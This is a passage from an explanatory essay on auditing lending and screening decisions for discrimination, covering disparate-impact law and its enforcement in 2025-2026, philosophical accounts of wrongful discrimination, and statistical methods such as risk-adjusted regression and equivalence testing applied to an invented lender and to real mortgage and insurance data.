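The reasoning in Test-Achats was narrower than the American court's. The EU legislature had set out to make premiums equal for men and women, and an exception with no end date worked against that aim. The result was broader, though, because it applied to insurers themselves, while Manhart and Norris bind only employers. Test-Achats also cost some women money, since young women had been paying less than young men for car insurance.

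### Enforcement at the end of 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can change which cases the government brings and which regulations it keeps.

In September 2025, the EEOC moved to close pending employment complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion against disparate-impact liability under Title VII. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, read the opinion as a sign that the administration will no longer pursue such claims, but note that a later administration could overrule it.

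The CFPB proposed its change to the lending rules in November 2025 and finalized it in 2026. Borrowers can still argue that the credit statute itself covers disparate impact, but they now have to argue against the agency's reading of it.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulation and leave the matter to the courts. HUD had already removed its guidance on tenant screening from its website, and the EEOC had removed its guidance on hiring algorithms, according to the Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*.

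The change may matter most for organisations that receive federal money, which include many hospitals and universities. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids them to discriminate by race, but the Supreme Court held in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination, so only the government could enforce the disparate-impact regulations. Bains notes that the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations in December 2025 without taking public comment.

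Elsewhere, private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims without the government. Title VII still contains the steps that Congress added in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through screening software made by Workday and was rejected every time. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim.

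States can also act. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over its use of AI and other alleged consumer protection violations. The federal government is trying to limit such action. A second executive order, in December 2025, told agencies to argue that existing federal law overrides state laws on AI, an argument Bains considers far-fetched.

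Disparate-impact law may also face a challenge in the Supreme Court, where Justice Scalia questioned in 2009 whether it is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The case, which Gillman, Graber and Whittington summarize in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, concerned a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White candidates had passed at much higher rates than Black candidates, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court ruled that this was itself disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. An employer that responds to an impact audit by discarding results because of race can therefore break the law against disparate treatment.

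### What kind of evidence an audit should collect

Federal agencies that pursue only intentional discrimination have little use for an audit that reports just approval rates by group. Evidence that the same applicant would have received a different decision as a member of another group is more useful to them. The court in Manhart considered a similar question, whether the department would have treated each woman differently if she had been a man.

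Evidence of unequal treatment is easier to get from software than from people. Civil rights groups have long sent pairs of testers to landlords to see whether both testers get the same answer, and in 1982 the Supreme Court allowed a tester to sue over false information about housing. Kim and Eisler propose extending this right to sue to people who test algorithms with invented applicants. An auditor with access to a model can also run the same application twice, changing only the applicant's group. A difference in the results shows that the group, or whatever the auditor used to signal it, affected the decision, but it does not prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

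Bains argues that evidence of this kind cannot replace evidence of disparate impact in AI cases. Few developers set out to discriminate, and many keep their data and models secret, so rejected applicants can rarely show why a system rejected them. A disparate-impact suit gives the applicant access to the company's records. If the records show that the model used race or sex, the applicant can add a claim of intentional discrimination. The threat of a suit also gives companies a reason to look for fairer models before they release one.

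Kim and Eisler argue that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than it suits people. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), women challenged pay and promotion decisions that thousands of managers had made at their own discretion, and the Supreme Court found no common practice that would let the women sue as one class. An algorithm, by contrast, applies one procedure to everybody, and in Mobley's case the judge called Workday's system a "unified policy". A company must also defend the particular features and weights in the algorithm it uses, which is difficult if its own engineers cannot explain the model.

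On this account, such suits are rare because plaintiffs lack information. Applicants may not know that an algorithm screened them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler would require companies to report decisions by race and sex, and would let regulators inspect the totals. They overstate how consistent algorithms are, though. A vendor can retrain a model and each customer may configure it differently, so a test describes only the version that the auditor ran.

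An audit of treatment alone can miss unequal outcomes, as a housing case shows. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, had paid her rent on time for 16 years when a screening program made by SafeRent Solutions led a landlord to turn her down. As Bains describes it, the program failed to take proper account of vouchers, which housing authorities use to pay about 73% of the rent. Black and Hispanic people hold a disproportionate share of these vouchers. SafeRent eventually settled the suit. If the program ignored race, an auditor who changed only the applicant's race would have got the same score both times, because the error was in how the program treated everyone with a voucher.

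## Whether unequal treatment is wrong when nobody ends up worse off

Courts rarely accept equal results as an excuse, but they apply statutes, and a practice can be unlawful without being morally wrong. A moral defence of the invented lender would run like this:

1. Discrimination is wrong, when it is wrong, because it makes people worse off.
2. Group 2's smaller loans made nobody worse off.
3. So the smaller loans were not wrong.

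Philosophers have mostly attacked the first premise. An auditor usually has more reason to doubt the second.

### Whether discrimination is wrong only because of harm

The first premise is the harm-based account of discrimination, which the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defended in *Born Free and Equal*. It fits most ordinary cases, since employers who refuse to hire Black applicants deprive them of jobs and income. It also helps explain why many people judge affirmative action differently. As Bengtson notes in *Is Discrimination Harmful?*, ordinary discrimination usually hurts people who are already worse off, while affirmative action aims to benefit them.

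Lippert-Rasmussen also described a hard case for the harm-based account. In the 1930s, the head of a German university discriminates against a Jewish lecturer over a promotion. This forces the lecturer to emigrate to the United States, where he ends up much better off. The head seems to have wronged him without making him worse off. A defender of the account can reply that the head had every reason to expect harm, or that the act helped sustain a system that harmed many others. The defender can also change the comparison and ask how the lecturer would have fared if nobody had discriminated against him from then on.

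*Harmless Discrimination* (Slavny and Parr, 2016) describes a case designed to block all of these replies. Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, rejects dark-skinned applicants because she does not want them around her. She secretly arranges extra places for them at Oxford, and would not reject anyone she could not place. The applicants do not mind which university they attend. Helen still seems to wrong them, even though the good result is no accident, nobody learns of her motive, and the applicants face no further discrimination.

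Another possible reply is that losing the Cambridge place is a harm even if the Oxford place makes up for it. Sangiuliano, in *Discrimination*, the 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this a local rather than a global disadvantage. A woman who loses her job because of her sex and then finds a better-paid one is worse off locally, though not overall. On this view, the lender's defence would fail, because a smaller loan is a local loss to anyone who wanted a larger one. But discrimination by definition involves some disadvantage. If any local disadvantage is enough to make it wrong, then all discrimination is wrong by definition, and the account no longer explains much.

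Slavny and Parr also describe cases without even a local loss. In one, a teacher gives pupils unjustified detentions but spares those from ethnic minorities because she dislikes their company. In another version of the Cambridge case, Helen lets the applicants keep their places and adds an offer from Oxford, which they prefer.

A wider notion of harm might cover these cases too. Perhaps an insult to people's dignity harms them even if they never find out, just as destroying a philosopher's unpublished masterpiece might harm its author. Slavny and Parr object that if every objectionable motive counts as a harm, the harm-based account no longer differs from its rivals. That is a good objection to the theory, but it does not help the lender, because if insults are harms, the first premise can still be true but the second is false whenever the lender acted out of contempt.

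The philosopher Richard Arneson denies that harmless acts of this kind are wrong. He argues that angrily sticking pins in a Justin Bieber doll may be stupid but wrongs nobody. Parr, in *Revisiting Harmless Discrimination*, agrees about the doll but points out that the pins have no chance of affecting Bieber. Parr thinks a bad motive can make discrimination wrong only if the act has some chance of affecting its target, though the effect need not be harmful. Cutting someone's loan easily meets that condition.

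The most useful defence of the harm-based account for an auditor comes from Arneson, who has suggested that discrimination may be wrong because it breaks a rule that prevents harm overall, even if a particular breach does none. People who judge case by case will often be mistaken about which discrimination is harmless, and, as the clinic's records showed, they may have little evidence to judge by. Someone who cares only about harm can therefore support a flat ban on cutting loans because of a borrower's group. This defence does not explain why Helen wrongs her *applicants*, rather than merely breaking a useful rule.

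In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) no longer expects one factor to explain what makes discrimination wrong in every case, and calls the prospects of any such account "bleak". He finds that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain the familiar kinds.

### Respect, meaning and freedom

In *Discrimination and Disrespect*, Eidelson argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it shows disrespect for someone as a person. This disrespect lies in how the decision-maker deliberates. An employer who fires a woman because of her sex treats her sex as a reason to give her interests less weight, which it is not. Slavny and Parr similarly argue that Helen goes wrong by treating skin colour as a reason to reject people.

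Other philosophers look at what an act expresses. On the account that Hellman (2014) gives in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, an act wrongfully discriminates when it expresses denigration and the person acting has power over the person affected. The victim does not have to feel humiliated, so segregation also wrongs the people who defy it. Nor does anyone have to know. Hellman imagines an employer who secretly prefers men and has one last post to fill before being laid off. The choice demeans the women it passes over, because it would have that meaning if people knew about it. (The Supreme Court relied on a related idea, stigma, when it let Robert Mathews sue with no money at stake.)

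It is less clear that an act's meaning matters in its own right. Sangiuliano gives the example of a tourist who says a slur without knowing what it means. If the slur hurts nobody and the tourist is not to blame for not knowing, it is hard to say what is wrong with the act.

Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality*, holds that discrimination can wrong people in several ways, including by denying them "deliberative freedom", the freedom to shape one's life without constantly having to treat a trait, such as one's sex, as a drawback. Her example is the Indian sprinter Dutee Chand, whom the international athletics federation suspended for refusing to lower her natural testosterone. Chand successfully challenged the federation's rules in 2015. She described moving away from her parents' town and hesitating to meet female friends because of what people said about her gender. Moreau takes Chand's complaint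 to be about more than rank or the chance to compete. People do not always have a right to this freedom, because the interests of others, including rival runners, also count.

Moreau's account is a problem for the second premise as much as the first, since a person who loses freedom is worse off in one respect, whatever the measured outcome. It fits secret discrimination less easily, because a borrower who never learns of a treatment gap cannot plan around it, though a smaller loan still limits what the borrower can do.

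All three accounts could condemn the lender for taking $1,000 off loans because of the borrowers' group. They disagree more about the $2,000 that comes through income and credit history. Eidelson thinks many forms of discrimination are wrong only because of their effects, so proof that the $2,000 did no harm would be a defence. But Sangiuliano reports that Hellman sees a further wrong in compounding an earlier injustice. The lender might do this if group 2 earns less because employers discriminated against it. Moreau thinks a decision-maker who unjustifiably burdens a group without meaning to can still be negligent, by failing to treat the group's interests as equally important.

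### Worse off than what?

Suppose a college promises twelve hours of tutoring for a licensing exam to every trainee in two groups of 100. It gives each trainee in group 1 ten hours and each trainee in group 2 five. In each group, 80 trainees pass. In group 2, 88 would have passed with ten hours of tutoring and 90 with twelve.

| Baseline for group 2 | Passes at the baseline | Actual passes | Loss |
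|---|---|---|---|
| The other group's result | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Its own result under equal treatment | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Its own result with what the college owed it | 90 | 80 | 10 |

Group 2 matched group 1 but still had eight fewer passes than it would have had without the treatment gap. The lender's defence does not account for this possibility because it uses "worse off" in two senses. The first premise compares people with how they would otherwise have fared, while the evidence for the second compares them with another group. Equal repayment would support the second premise only with some further reason to think that group 2 would have done no better on group 1's terms.

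Even a correct estimate of that effect may be only an average. If the smaller loans saved 30 people from default and pushed 30 others into it, the average effect on repayment would be zero. The premise is that *nobody* was worse off, which is a much stronger claim.

The auditor also has to decide what size of loan both groups would have received under equal treatment. If the lender would have cut group 1's loans to $7,000 to match group 2's, the unequal treatment did not leave group 2 any worse off.

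Another difficulty arises when something else would have caused the same loss. Suppose a loan officer cuts an application because of the applicant's group, but a manager would have made the same cut if the officer had not. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, the officer's decision made no difference. Lippert-Rasmussen considers two other baselines that avoid this result. One removes the discriminatory act and any later discrimination, and the other assumes that everyone acts permissibly from then on. Neither helps when the alternative cause involves no wrongdoing. In Bengtson's example, a gunman kills a man he chose because the man is Black, but a truck would have killed the man almost immediately afterwards. The killing is still wrong, and choosing the victim by race seems to add to the wrong.

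The entitlement baseline can give a different answer from the other two. Group 1's trainees also got less than the college promised, so giving everyone ten hours would have closed the treatment gap but left both groups with less than they were promised. If the college had promised nothing and group 1 had bought its extra hours at a price open to everyone, group 2 might have lost passes without being denied anything it was owed. Using this baseline requires deciding whether people are entitled to a fair procedure, a fair result or both.

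### Fair procedures and fair results

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can relate to a just result:

- **Perfect procedural justice:** there is an independent standard for a just result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, the slices will be equal.
- **Imperfect procedural justice:** there is a standard but no guarantee. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but it sometimes fails.
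- **Pure procedural justice:** there is no independent standard, so whatever a fair procedure produces is just. Winnings from a series of fair bets are an example.

If lending were a case of pure procedural justice, only the fairness of the procedure would matter, and equal repayment would not excuse unequal treatment. Lending and medicine are closer to imperfect procedural justice. Lenders and doctors make mistakes about people who have some claim to credit or care, and a bad procedure can produce an acceptable result by luck, just as a judge who tosses a coin will sometimes reach the right verdict.

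Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that even an imperfect procedure must satisfy both procedural fairness and distributive justice. Procedural fairness requires a legitimate purpose and equal treatment. Distributive justice requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate and that the results fit a just distribution across society. However, Hinsch's formal test of equal treatment is the sufficiency criterion, which checks whether a model's predictions are equally reliable for each group but overlooks differences in loan size.

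Checking only the procedure or only the results misses some unfairness. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) point out in *The Long Arc of Fairness* that a procedure that ignores race can reproduce past discrimination through other data. Good results can also hide unfairness, since a bank that lends only to wealthy people may predict repayment very accurately while people from poorer families never get the chance to start a business.

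In *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, Cangiotti and Loi (2022) define a group-fair procedure as one that gives equally deserving people the same chances, whatever their other traits. They prove that a procedure that makes mistakes can guarantee this for all possible groups only if it involves chance or treats everyone alike. Otherwise, someone can always find two morally arbitrary groups that it treats unfairly, for instance by sorting innocent defendants according to the facts that led to their convictions. The proof does not rule out fairness between particular groups, such as women and men, but an auditor has to say which groups matter and why.

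### Merit or welfare

In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) asks instead whose interests the results measure. Kasy imagines a company that uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will add most to profits. It passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because it predicts that she will have children and he will care for elderly relatives. An economist finds no discrimination, because the algorithm maximizes profits as intended.

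Kasy calls this way of judging decisions the fairness paradigm. Under it, unequal merit justifies unequal treatment, where merit is a person's contribution to the decision-maker's goal. An employer who pays a wage *w* should hire everyone whose expected contribution exceeds *w*, and bias is a departure from that rule. If group membership helps to predict the contribution, using it counts as fair. The alternative, the welfare paradigm, judges decisions by how they affect people's lives, and usually gives more weight to those who are worse off. For Lakisha and Jamal, the relevant effect is how much income and status they lost by missing the promotions.

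The two paradigms can also disagree in the other direction. Kasy describes a university that admits minority students with lower predicted grades. An auditor who judges by merit calls this biased, while one who judges by welfare asks how admission affects the students' education and careers.

In Kasy's scheme, repayment measures merit because it is what the bank wants from a borrower. Equal repayment therefore suggests that the invented lender's loans served the *lender* about equally well in both groups. It does not show whether borrowers in group 2 could buy the van or finish the training course they needed the money for. Some may have repaid in full and still been worse off for having borrowed less.

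Judging by welfare alone also has a drawback, because it gives an auditor no reason to object to Helen. Kasy would still study bias as a cause of unequal welfare, but that would not explain what is wrong with contempt that harms no one.

### What an audit would have to report

Each position calls for different evidence:

| Position | What the auditor would report |
|---|---|
| Harm | How group 2 would have fared on group 1's terms, including who gained and who lost |
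| Respect | Whether group membership changed the decision, and the decision-maker's reasons |
| Meaning | The history of such treatment for this group, and the decision-maker's power over its members |
| Freedom | What people had to give up or plan around because of others' assumptions |
| Fair procedure | The purpose of the rule, and whether it treats relevantly similar people alike |
| Fair distribution | The burden on each person, and how it adds to existing inequalities |
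| Merit | Whether the treatment gap matches differences in expected contribution to the decision-maker's goal |
| Welfare | The effect on people's lives, with more weight on those who are worse off |

An auditor can answer only some of these questions from statistical records. Establishing the reasons for the treatment and its meaning takes internal documents, interviews and some knowledge of history, and the auditor may need to ask the people affected how it changed their freedom and welfare. Under all of the positions, an auditor would need to do more than find that the two groups repaid at the same rate.

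## Measuring the treatment gap and showing that outcomes are equal

An auditor first has to establish that the invented lender gave group 2 worse loans and that the two groups repaid at the same rate. Comparing averages is not enough to establish either. The auditor can then ask whether the smaller loans helped group 2.

### What the decision-maker sets

The auditor first lists everything the lender controls: approval, loan amount, duration, interest rate, fees and collateral. Two standard lending datasets mix some of these terms with the applicant's own features. German Credit lists each loan's amount and duration alongside facts such as the applicant's savings, and Home Credit does the same with the loan's amount and regular payment. Majumdar and colleagues reclassified these four columns as terms the lender controls before comparing how lenders treated women and men.

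Mortgage data have the same problem. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, linked two sources on US mortgages from 2018, one that records borrowers' sex but not repayment and another that records repayment but not sex. The linked file has 9,195 borrowers with a recorded sex. Its features include credit score and income, but also the interest rate and the unpaid balance, which are terms of the loan. Two other features depend on both the borrower and the loan. The loan-to-value ratio divides the amount borrowed by the property's value, and the debt-to-income ratio normally includes payments on the new mortgage.

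This does little harm in a model that predicts default, like the one Fang and colleagues were building. But an auditor who adjusted for those ratios when comparing loan sizes would understate the gap. The list also leaves out fees and loan length, so an auditor could not check those for differences.

Loan size also depends on what the applicant asked for. The amount requested is a covariate and the amount offered is a treatment decision, but a file of completed loans may show only the agreed amount. If women ask for smaller mortgages because they are buying cheaper homes, the bank did not cause that part of the gap.

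### Which direction is worse

In the linked mortgage data, women owe $192,509 on average and men owe $223,060. Women may be disadvantaged by getting smaller loans, though smaller loans also leave them with less debt. Men pay a slightly higher average interest rate, 4.94% compared with 4.91% for women, a difference of about $60 a year on a $200,000 loan.

A higher interest rate is worse for any borrower. A smaller loan is worse for someone who needed the full $10,000 for a van, is better for someone who could not have repaid that much, and makes no difference to someone who asked for only $7,000. A longer loan lowers each payment but adds to the total interest.

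Before looking at the data, the auditor should write down whether a higher or lower value of each loan term counts as worse, and for which borrowers. For loan size, one sensible rule is to count an offer as worse if it is smaller than the applicant requested. Without such rules, an auditor can nearly always find some term on which some group did worse.

### Adjusting for too little or too much

The auditor must next choose which covariates to hold fixed. Leaving out something the lender legitimately considered can make equal treatment look unequal, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. The opposite mistake, included-variable bias, is holding fixed something that differs between the groups but has little to do with repayment, and so hiding a real gap. The legal scholar Ian Ayres illustrates it with the Duke Power case, which was a dispute over a diploma requirement. An auditor who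 compared only workers with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap because the comparison would have hidden the effect of that requirement.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose a method called risk-adjusted regression. They first use everything on record to estimate each person's risk. For a lender this would be the chance of default, and in their main example it is the chance that a person whom the police have stopped is carrying a weapon. They then compare people from different groups who have the same estimated risk, and hold nothing else fixed:

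log-odds of the decision = group effect + function of risk

A covariate counts only to the extent that it predicts risk. The last step is to check how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

They applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table gives the odds of being frisked relative to the odds for white pedestrians.

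| What the comparison holds fixed | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for everything removes most of the disparity in frisk rates. But the controls include variables such as the officer's note of "furtive movements", which correlates with race but is a weak predictor of whether someone has a weapon. Adjusting for risk alone makes the disparity larger than in the raw data, because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed (2.7%, against 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic people). If officers had frisked according to risk, they would have frisked white people more often.

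Officers may have noticed signs of danger that they did not record. Jung and colleagues therefore tested their results by assuming a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Under that assumption, Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had higher odds of a frisk than white pedestrians at the same risk.

The second and third rows of the table measure different things. In a simulation, frisks depended on the recorded circumstances but never directly on race. A regression with every control correctly showed almost no racial difference. Risk-adjusted regression gave an odds ratio of about 1.6 to 1.7, which was also correct, because the simulated officers responded to circumstances that did not predict weapons. The first result concerns disparate treatment and the second disparate impact, so an auditor should report both.

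Applying the method to loan sizes takes an extra step because the risk of default depends on the loan. If the auditor estimated each borrower's risk from the loan they received, group 2 might look safer only because its loans were smaller. Majumdar and colleagues suggest averaging the predicted risk over a common set of loan terms, so that the score reflects the borrower rather than the lender's past decisions.

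### Direct and total gaps

Majumdar and colleagues estimated the total and direct gaps in mortgage size for two states in 2017. In New York, a woman would typically have had a loan about $29,500 larger if she had been a man, counting the effects of sex on income and other covariates. With those covariates held fixed, the direct gap was about $6,700. In Texas, the total gap was $19,400 and the direct gap was $2,700. An audit that reported only the direct gap would leave out most of the difference in borrowing, and one that reported only the total gap would greatly overstate how much banks responded to sex itself.

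The two gaps can point in opposite directions. In the Home Credit data, women's loans were about 7,900 rupees smaller than men's overall. With covariates held fixed, women's loans were about 800 rupees larger and their regular payments were lower.

Estimating the direct gap requires stronger assumptions than estimating the total gap, because an unrecorded factor that affects both income and repayment can distort the direct gap but not the total gap. Majumdar and colleagues take the position of a lender that can see its own files, and acknowledge that an outside auditor may lack some of the terms or covariates.

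Holding more things fixed also narrows what counts as group membership. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes an experiment in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships. They wore similar clothes, drove similar rented cars and followed a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. But if dealers also react to differences in dress or manner that they associate with race, the experiment did not measure that part of the discrimination. The chapter therefore describes such estimates as lower bounds.

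The auditor should also give a margin of error, but the usual formula for it can fail when a computer program sets the terms. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that a pricing program gives the same customer the same quote every time. The scatter around an auditor's regression line therefore comes from the parts of the pricing rule that the line doesn't capture, not from random noise. Huang and Hooker recommend "robust" standard errors, which do not assume that the scatter is equally wide for all customers.

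They tested this on car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois insurers for one standard driver in 923 zip codes. The robust standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so no single correction would have worked. Every insurer charged more in zip codes where at least half the residents were not white, by $34 to $158 a year after adjustment for local risk and for being in Chicago. Insurers had disputed an earlier analysis of the same quotes because its measure of local risk pooled losses across companies and so might not match any one insurer's own assessment. If the insurers are right, omitted-variable bias may explain some of the gap.

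### The Equal Treatment Inspector

A model can also give two groups the same decisions for different reasons. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, developed the "Equal Treatment Inspector" to detect this. The auditor needs to be able to run the lender's model, and proceeds as follows:

1. Split each applicant's score into contributions from the features, using Shapley values. These divide the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among the features. In a simple model that adds up independent features, each contribution is the feature's weight times the applicant's distance from the average.
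2. Train a second model, the Inspector, to guess each applicant's group from the contributions alone.
3. Test the Inspector on new applicants. The measure is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Pure guessing gives 0.5.
4. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, find out which contributions gave the group away.

Mougan and colleagues use "equal outcomes" to mean equal decision rates, so their comparison is only about treatment. The Inspector does not use repayment.

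They prove that if the contributions have the same distribution in both groups, the scores do too, since a score is the sum of its contributions plus a constant. The reverse does not hold. Suppose a lender's model sets loan size by adding one amount for income and another for savings. Group 1 has high incomes and low savings, group 2 has the opposite, and the totals match. Loan sizes do not differ between the groups, but the Inspector can guess an applicant's group from whether income raised or lowered the loan.

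An Inspector that beats chance does not prove that the model treats groups differently, although Ferrara (2026), one of the Inspector's developers, argues that it does in the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. The model in the example applies one formula to everybody, and two people with the same income and savings would get the same loan whatever their group, so the direct gap is zero. The Inspector beat chance because the groups differ in features that the model uses. This is useful to know, since group 2 would lose out if the lender stopped counting savings, but it does not show that anyone's group changed their loan.

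An Inspector that does no better than chance does not prove equal treatment. It may be too simple to find the pattern, or have too few applicants to learn from. The auditor also cannot rely on checking only the contribution of the group attribute. If a model never uses sex, the contribution of sex can be zero even when the decisions depend on sex through other features.

### A non-significant difference is not equality

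In the invented lender's records, 920 of 1,000 borrowers repaid in each group. A significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the true rates were equal. A difference of zero is unsurprising, but the same records could easily arise if group 2's true repayment rate were a percentage point lower. The test can miss a serious gap in a small sample, and it will find a trivial one significant in a very large sample.

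Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Drug regulators adopted it to check that two versions of a medicine work alike, and Huang and Hooker apply it to fairness audits. The auditor starts from the assumption that the gap is *at least* as large as the tolerance, and looks for evidence against it. In practice, this means calculating a 90% confidence interval for the gap, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. There are three possible verdicts:

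- **Pass:** the whole interval lies within the tolerance.
- **Fail:** the whole interval lies outside it.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval crosses the edge, so the auditor needs more data.

The table applies a tolerance of one percentage point to some invented results. The gap is group 1's repayment rate minus group 2's.

| Repayment rates | Borrowers per group | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significance test | Equivalence test |
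|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.0% and 92.0% | 1,000 | −2.0 to 2.0 | Not significant | Inconclusive |
| 93.0% and 91.0% | 1,000 | 0.0 to 4.0 | Not significant | Inconclusive |
| 93.0% and 92.5% | 50,000 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Significant | Pass |
| 93.0% and 91.0% | 20,000 | 1.6 to 2.4 | Significant | Fail |

The first row shows the invented lender, whose two groups repaid at exactly the same rate. But 1,000 borrowers in each group are too few to establish that the true rates are equal to within one percentage point.

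An audit's result depends heavily on the tolerance it allows. Huang and Hooker required insurers to meet two limits. The ratio between premiums had to satisfy the 80% rule, and the difference could be no more than 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. All 34 insurers failed. Garrison, for example, charged about 9% more in the minority zip codes, which is well within the ratio limit, but the $34 difference was too large.

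The 80% rule would be far too loose for repayment, because it would let one group's repayment rate fall from 93% to 74%, more than tripling its defaults. Even a one-point tolerance would let a 7% default rate rise to 8%, which is about 14% more defaults. An auditor should consider the harm when setting the tolerance. Huang and Hooker would have the auditor set it in advance, along with the covariates, the outcome and the method of calculating errors.

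Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, put the burden of proof on the accuser instead. Their certification test assumes that the gap is within the tolerance and declares a violation only if the data rule that out. In large samples, this limits the risk of a false accusation to a chosen level, such as 5%, even when the true gap is exactly at the tolerance. They also offer screening tests for early warnings, which raise more false alarms but miss fewer violations.

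A regulator deciding whether to impose a fine might prefer the certification test. A lender that wants to prove repayment is equal has to pass an equivalence test instead, because the certification test can miss a violation when there is too little data.

### How many people an audit needs

For an ordinary significance test, the number of people required in each group is roughly

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

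where p is the success rate and d is the gap the auditor wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. For a success rate of 93% and a one-point gap, the calculation is

n = 0.1302 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 10,200

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people.

An equivalence test with a one-point tolerance needs slightly more borrowers. If the true rates are identical, the lender needs about 11,150 borrowers in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. If the true gap is half a point, which is within the tolerance, the lender needs about 32,200 in each group, because the confidence interval must be narrower to stay within the one-point limit.

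For identical rates, the formula in Huang and Hooker's protocol gives a sample size of only about 8,050 borrowers in each group. The formula accounts for one edge of the tolerance at a time, but the interval can cross either edge. At that sample size, a lender with no gap would pass only about 60% of the time.

The smaller group limits what an audit can find. If it has 500 members, the interval extends at least 1.9 points to either side, however large the other group is. Ferrara's thesis describes a "no-power zone", in which a group is too small for an audit to detect unfairness of a given size. It proposes standard tests for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones, but no method can supply information that the sample lacks. When the sample is too small, an auditor can only widen the tolerance, pool several years of data or report that the result is inconclusive.

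### Equal repayment in the 2018 mortgages

In Fang and colleagues' data, 93.1% of women and 93.2% of men avoided default. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.891), but that isn't strong evidence of equality. The group averages imply that the dataset has only about 3,800 women and 5,400 men, and a significance test on samples of that size would miss a true one-point gap more than half the time.

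An equivalence test is more informative. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0.95 points in men's favour to 0.8 points in women's, so the data pass at a one-point tolerance, but narrowly and with some luck. Even if the true rates were identical, samples of this size would pass only about 18% of the time. At a half-point tolerance, the result is inconclusive.

Repayment was therefore roughly equal, while women's loans were about $30,600 smaller. This raw difference corresponds to the total gap, so it does not yet show that lenders treated women worse. The women reported lower incomes, averaging $88,000 against $131,000 for men, although a few extreme incomes distort both averages. Credit scores were almost the same. Without the amounts borrowers requested, an auditor cannot tell how much of the difference the lenders caused.

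### People who never got a loan

The mortgage file contains only people who received a mortgage. Nobody knows whether the applicants lenders refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Equal repayment rates among borrowers can hide a double standard. Suppose half of group 1's applicants have a 98% chance of repaying and the other half 86%, and the lender approves them all. In group 2, half have a 92% chance and half 86%, and the lender approves only the stronger half. In both groups, 92% of borrowers repay, but the lender has refused people in group 2 who were as likely to repay as some it approved in group 1.

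Repayment rates can differ between groups even when a bank applies the same cutoff to both. In an example from Jung and colleagues, a bank approves everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Among those approved, the white applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and the Black applicants have a 99% chance.

Records of approved loans only loosely limit what the repayment rate would have been if every applicant had been approved. If a lender approved 80% of applicants and 93% of those repaid, the rate for all applicants could have been anywhere from 74% to 94%. To narrow this range, the auditor can estimate the refused applicants' chances of repaying from approved applicants with similar records. Jung and colleagues made the same kind of estimate for pedestrians whom officers had not frisked. The estimate assumes that the lender knew nothing relevant about the refused applicants beyond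 what was in their records, so it needs the same check for hidden factors.

The missing applicants matter for Fang and colleagues' main finding too. They argue that equal approval rates can conceal "masked inequality", because women whom a model rejects may have to improve their finances more than rejected men to win approval. In their test, a model with almost equal approval rates left rejected women further from the cutoff. But the "rejected" people were borrowers who had actually received mortgages and whom the model judged risky. The gap between women's and men's results also varied a lot across five runs, averaging 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.093. The idea is useful for an audit, but the test provides little evidence about women whom lenders actually turned away.

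### Outcomes that stand in for others

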